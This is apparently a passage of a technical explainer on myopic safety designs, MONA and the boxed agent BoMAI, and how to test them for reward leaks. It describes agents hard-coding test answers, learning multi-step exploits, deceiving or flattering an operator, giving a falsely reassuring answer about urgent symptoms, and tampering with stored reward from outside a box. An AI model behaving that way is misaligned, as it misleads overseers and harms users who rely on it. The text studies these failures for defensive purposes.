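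5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The prediction market observes no outcomes, but it still teaches the agent the exploit. Traders who notice the slant in a loan summary will correctly predict a high reward, which raises the approval the agent receives. As in Carlsmith's gold-coin example, a good enough forecast gives the agent the same credit as the reward itself would. The horizon stays short when the overseer predicts only what a trusted person can understand and endorse.

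### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent cannot learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake and only later judged it brilliant, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. MONA can still exceed human performance, because people can often recognize a good step they would not have thought of. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the environment's reward.

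MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A longer step gives the agent more room to hide an exploit, and in the language model experiments a step was a whole output of up to 4,096 tokens. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

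A designer can also lengthen the horizon by counting a few more rewards before adding the approval. Unlike a discount factor, this gives no direct weight to rewards after the counted ones. Those rewards can still have an indirect effect, because the agent chooses its next action with a horizon that reaches one step further, which changes what the present action leads to. A longer horizon does not always help. In a three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the path worth −91.

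A MONA agent can also learn an exploit by luck. If the first half of the exploit happens to earn a good reward, the agent may learn it, and the second half then falls within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for exploits, but because of it they cannot prove that short-horizon training rules out any class of exploits. They also accept that a model may pursue exploits because of goals it acquired elsewhere, so myopic training does not guarantee a myopic agent.

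In 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the day, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. For example, they hard-code the answers to automated tests, a single-step exploit that MONA does not prevent. The need for some remedy has clearly grown since 2025, but the argument for MONA depends on how many of these exploits are spread over several steps.

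### A learned approver

Most overseers of large training runs would have to be learned models. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it leads to the exploit. The approval is the first probability minus the second. The best calibrated agent never used the exploit, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

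This result is weak evidence about safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. The agent's average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering for all 50 steps. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring back the exploit.

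Training the classifiers also requires examples labelled as exploits. MONA is appealing mainly because it should work even when nobody can recognize the exploit, so using an approver trained on these labels tests MONA on an easier problem.

### The boxed myopic agent

MONA keeps an agent from learning plans that its overseer does not understand. An earlier proposal, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), allows any plan within an episode but enforces the end of the episode physically. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode has *m* steps. If the operator chooses to open the door early, the episode ends before it opens and all remaining rewards are 0.

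BoMAI maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode ends. By then the operator has given all of the episode's rewards, so gaining power in the outside world cannot increase their sum.

BoMAI keeps a probability for each of a vast number of possible models of the world and plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become rare and that BoMAI's reward per episode is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, which they call human-level intelligence.

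The safety proof also has to deal with the possibility that the agent's world model is wrong about the barrier. Suppose one model defines the reward as the number the operator types, and another defines it as the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the data. An agent that plans with the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside the barrier that later changes the stored number. It would then be pursuing a goal beyond the episode while still maximizing what its model counts as this episode's reward.

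Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing models for using memory. If a model uses *l* cells of memory to predict events during an episode, its initial probability is multiplied by βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is closed should need extra cells. With β = 0.01, ten extra cells reduce its initial probability by a factor of 10²⁰. Under the theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which its actions cannot affect the episode's rewards through the outside world.

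### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates. BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world many times over, so nobody can build it as described.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that does link the rewards to the outside world uses more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
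- Every episode has a fixed last step, and no information leaves the room before it.

The evidence for the memory assumption is weak. Cohen and colleagues compared good agents for ten standard control tasks. Agents for tasks with more state variables tended to have wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a robot walking on rough ground. But these networks choose actions and do not model the world, and the harder tasks may need wide networks for other reasons. The paper presents the comparison only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

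To meet the isolation assumption, they sketch a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in a vacuum layer rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it gives no number of episodes after which the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that no reward follows once the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later treatment of the same agent, also makes only informal claims about this early period.

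Inside the room, BoMAI has an incentive to persuade, flatter or deceive the operator, because a correct answer earns more reward than a wrong one only if the operator can tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues reply that such a failure would not be catastrophic, so people could adjust the setup and try again. One suggestion is to ask in the next episode for the best argument against the previous answer. This reply is reasonable for deliberate plots but weaker for accidents, since the operator eventually leaves the room believing whatever earned the most reward, and the theorem does not limit what happens after that.

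The zero reward after the door opens creates another bias. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms with 20 steps left, and the honest answer is to go to hospital at once. BoMAI could lose up to 20 in reward by giving that answer, so it can earn more by saying that the symptoms are harmless. Any agent that earns positive rewards until its episode terminates has the same incentive to prolong the episode.

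### The details that hold the boundary in place

Both designs can lose their short horizon through small changes in how people implement them.

| Detail | MONA | Boxed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the return stops | After each step | At the last step of the episode |
| Critic across the cut | Must contribute nothing | None, because the agent plans with a model up to the cut |
| What the approver sees | The state and the action, but not the results | The conversation in the room, up to the last reward |
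| Selection among training runs | Must not favour high total reward | Outside the proof, which covers one agent |

The critic is the easiest part of MONA to get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues implement the method by splitting each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adding the approval to the reward and running an ordinary policy gradient update. These cuts are truncations by the usual rule, but the implementation has to treat them as terminations. Otherwise the critic's value estimates will bring later rewards back into the update, which MONA is meant to prevent.

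Suppose a critic in Camera Dropbox has learned that states with a blocked camera are worth 1.8 and others 0.9. With γ = 1 and bootstrapping at the cut, blocking the camera gains 0.9 over an alternative with the same reward and approval, but it gains nothing if the cut is treated as termination. A programmer who changes the flag from termination to truncation, thinking this corrects a mistake, would therefore bring back the exploit.

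Each reward must also stay matched to the right action. Heath's code collects experience from four environments in parallel before splitting it up, and it includes a test that each reward stays at its own step. An off-by-one error would credit each action with the next step's reward.

When the horizon is longer than one step, the agent's incentives depend on how often the objective counts approval. The formula by Farquhar and colleagues adds approval once, after the last reward within the horizon, while Heath's objective sums the approvals at every step within the horizon. Under Heath's objective, an agent with a four-step horizon can therefore gain by influencing how the overseer will judge its next three actions.

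Selecting among training runs can undo the short horizon that either design enforces. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings with which both methods worked and did not tune them to maximize a particular score. By contrast, a developer who trained ten MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would favour any that had found an exploit by chance, much as population-based training produced cooperators in the γ = 0 prisoner's dilemma. Adjusting the boxed agent's setup and trying again is also a form of selection. If people judge each version by what happened after the operator left, they select for effects outside the box.

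### Planting a reward past the boundary

To check for leaks, a developer can set up the pay-now example across the boundary. The agent can accept a reward of −1 on the last step before the boundary to cause a reward of 2 on the first step after it. Some effect of the agent's action must persist across the boundary, such as a box that stays where the agent pushed it. The overseer has no information about the later reward, so its approval is the same whether or not the agent accepts the −1.

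The most sensitive check is to train two copies of the agent with the same random seed, one with the planted reward and one without, and compare their training targets for paying. Both targets should be −1. The developer has to continue the comparison long enough that a critic could learn about the reward, because an untrained critic won't leak the reward into the targets even when the code is wrong.

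A behavioural test takes longer to show a leak than a check of the training targets, and it can miss a small one. If a fraction *w* of the later reward R leaks through, the agent gains by giving up 1 unit of immediate reward only when wR is greater than 1. A planted reward of 2 therefore reveals only leaks above 50%, while a reward of 1,000 reveals any above 0.1%. The behavioural test is still necessary because it can also detect the effects of selecting among runs, which do not appear in the targets. To detect these, the developer has to run the whole process, including the search for good settings.

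Two control conditions make the result easier to interpret.

| Where the reward of 2 arrives | No leak | Large leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut, if the agent pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the cut, if the agent pays | Declines | Pays |
| After the cut, whether or not it pays | Declines | Declines |

The first row shows that the agent can learn the connection. Without that row, an agent that declines may just be unable to learn it, which is the problem with Heath's learned approver. The last row shows whether the agent is responding to the consequence of paying or just behaving differently when more reward is available.

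Camera Dropbox is already a test of this type, with the second box as the planted reward. Ordinary PPO usually took the second box, which shows that the exploit was learnable, but PPO with MONA never did. In the loan experiment with the frozen copy, the test failed, and the failure showed that the leak was in the approval. A developer can check an approver separately by showing it the same state and action while varying what happens afterwards. If the approval changes, the approver has access to outcomes.

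Nobody can run BoMAI, but developers could run the same test on a practical system modelled on it, with the reward placed in the next episode. Testing the stored-memory problem requires more care, because an agent that learns from edited rewards may learn to optimize the stored number. Developers should run this test only on a copy that they discard afterwards.
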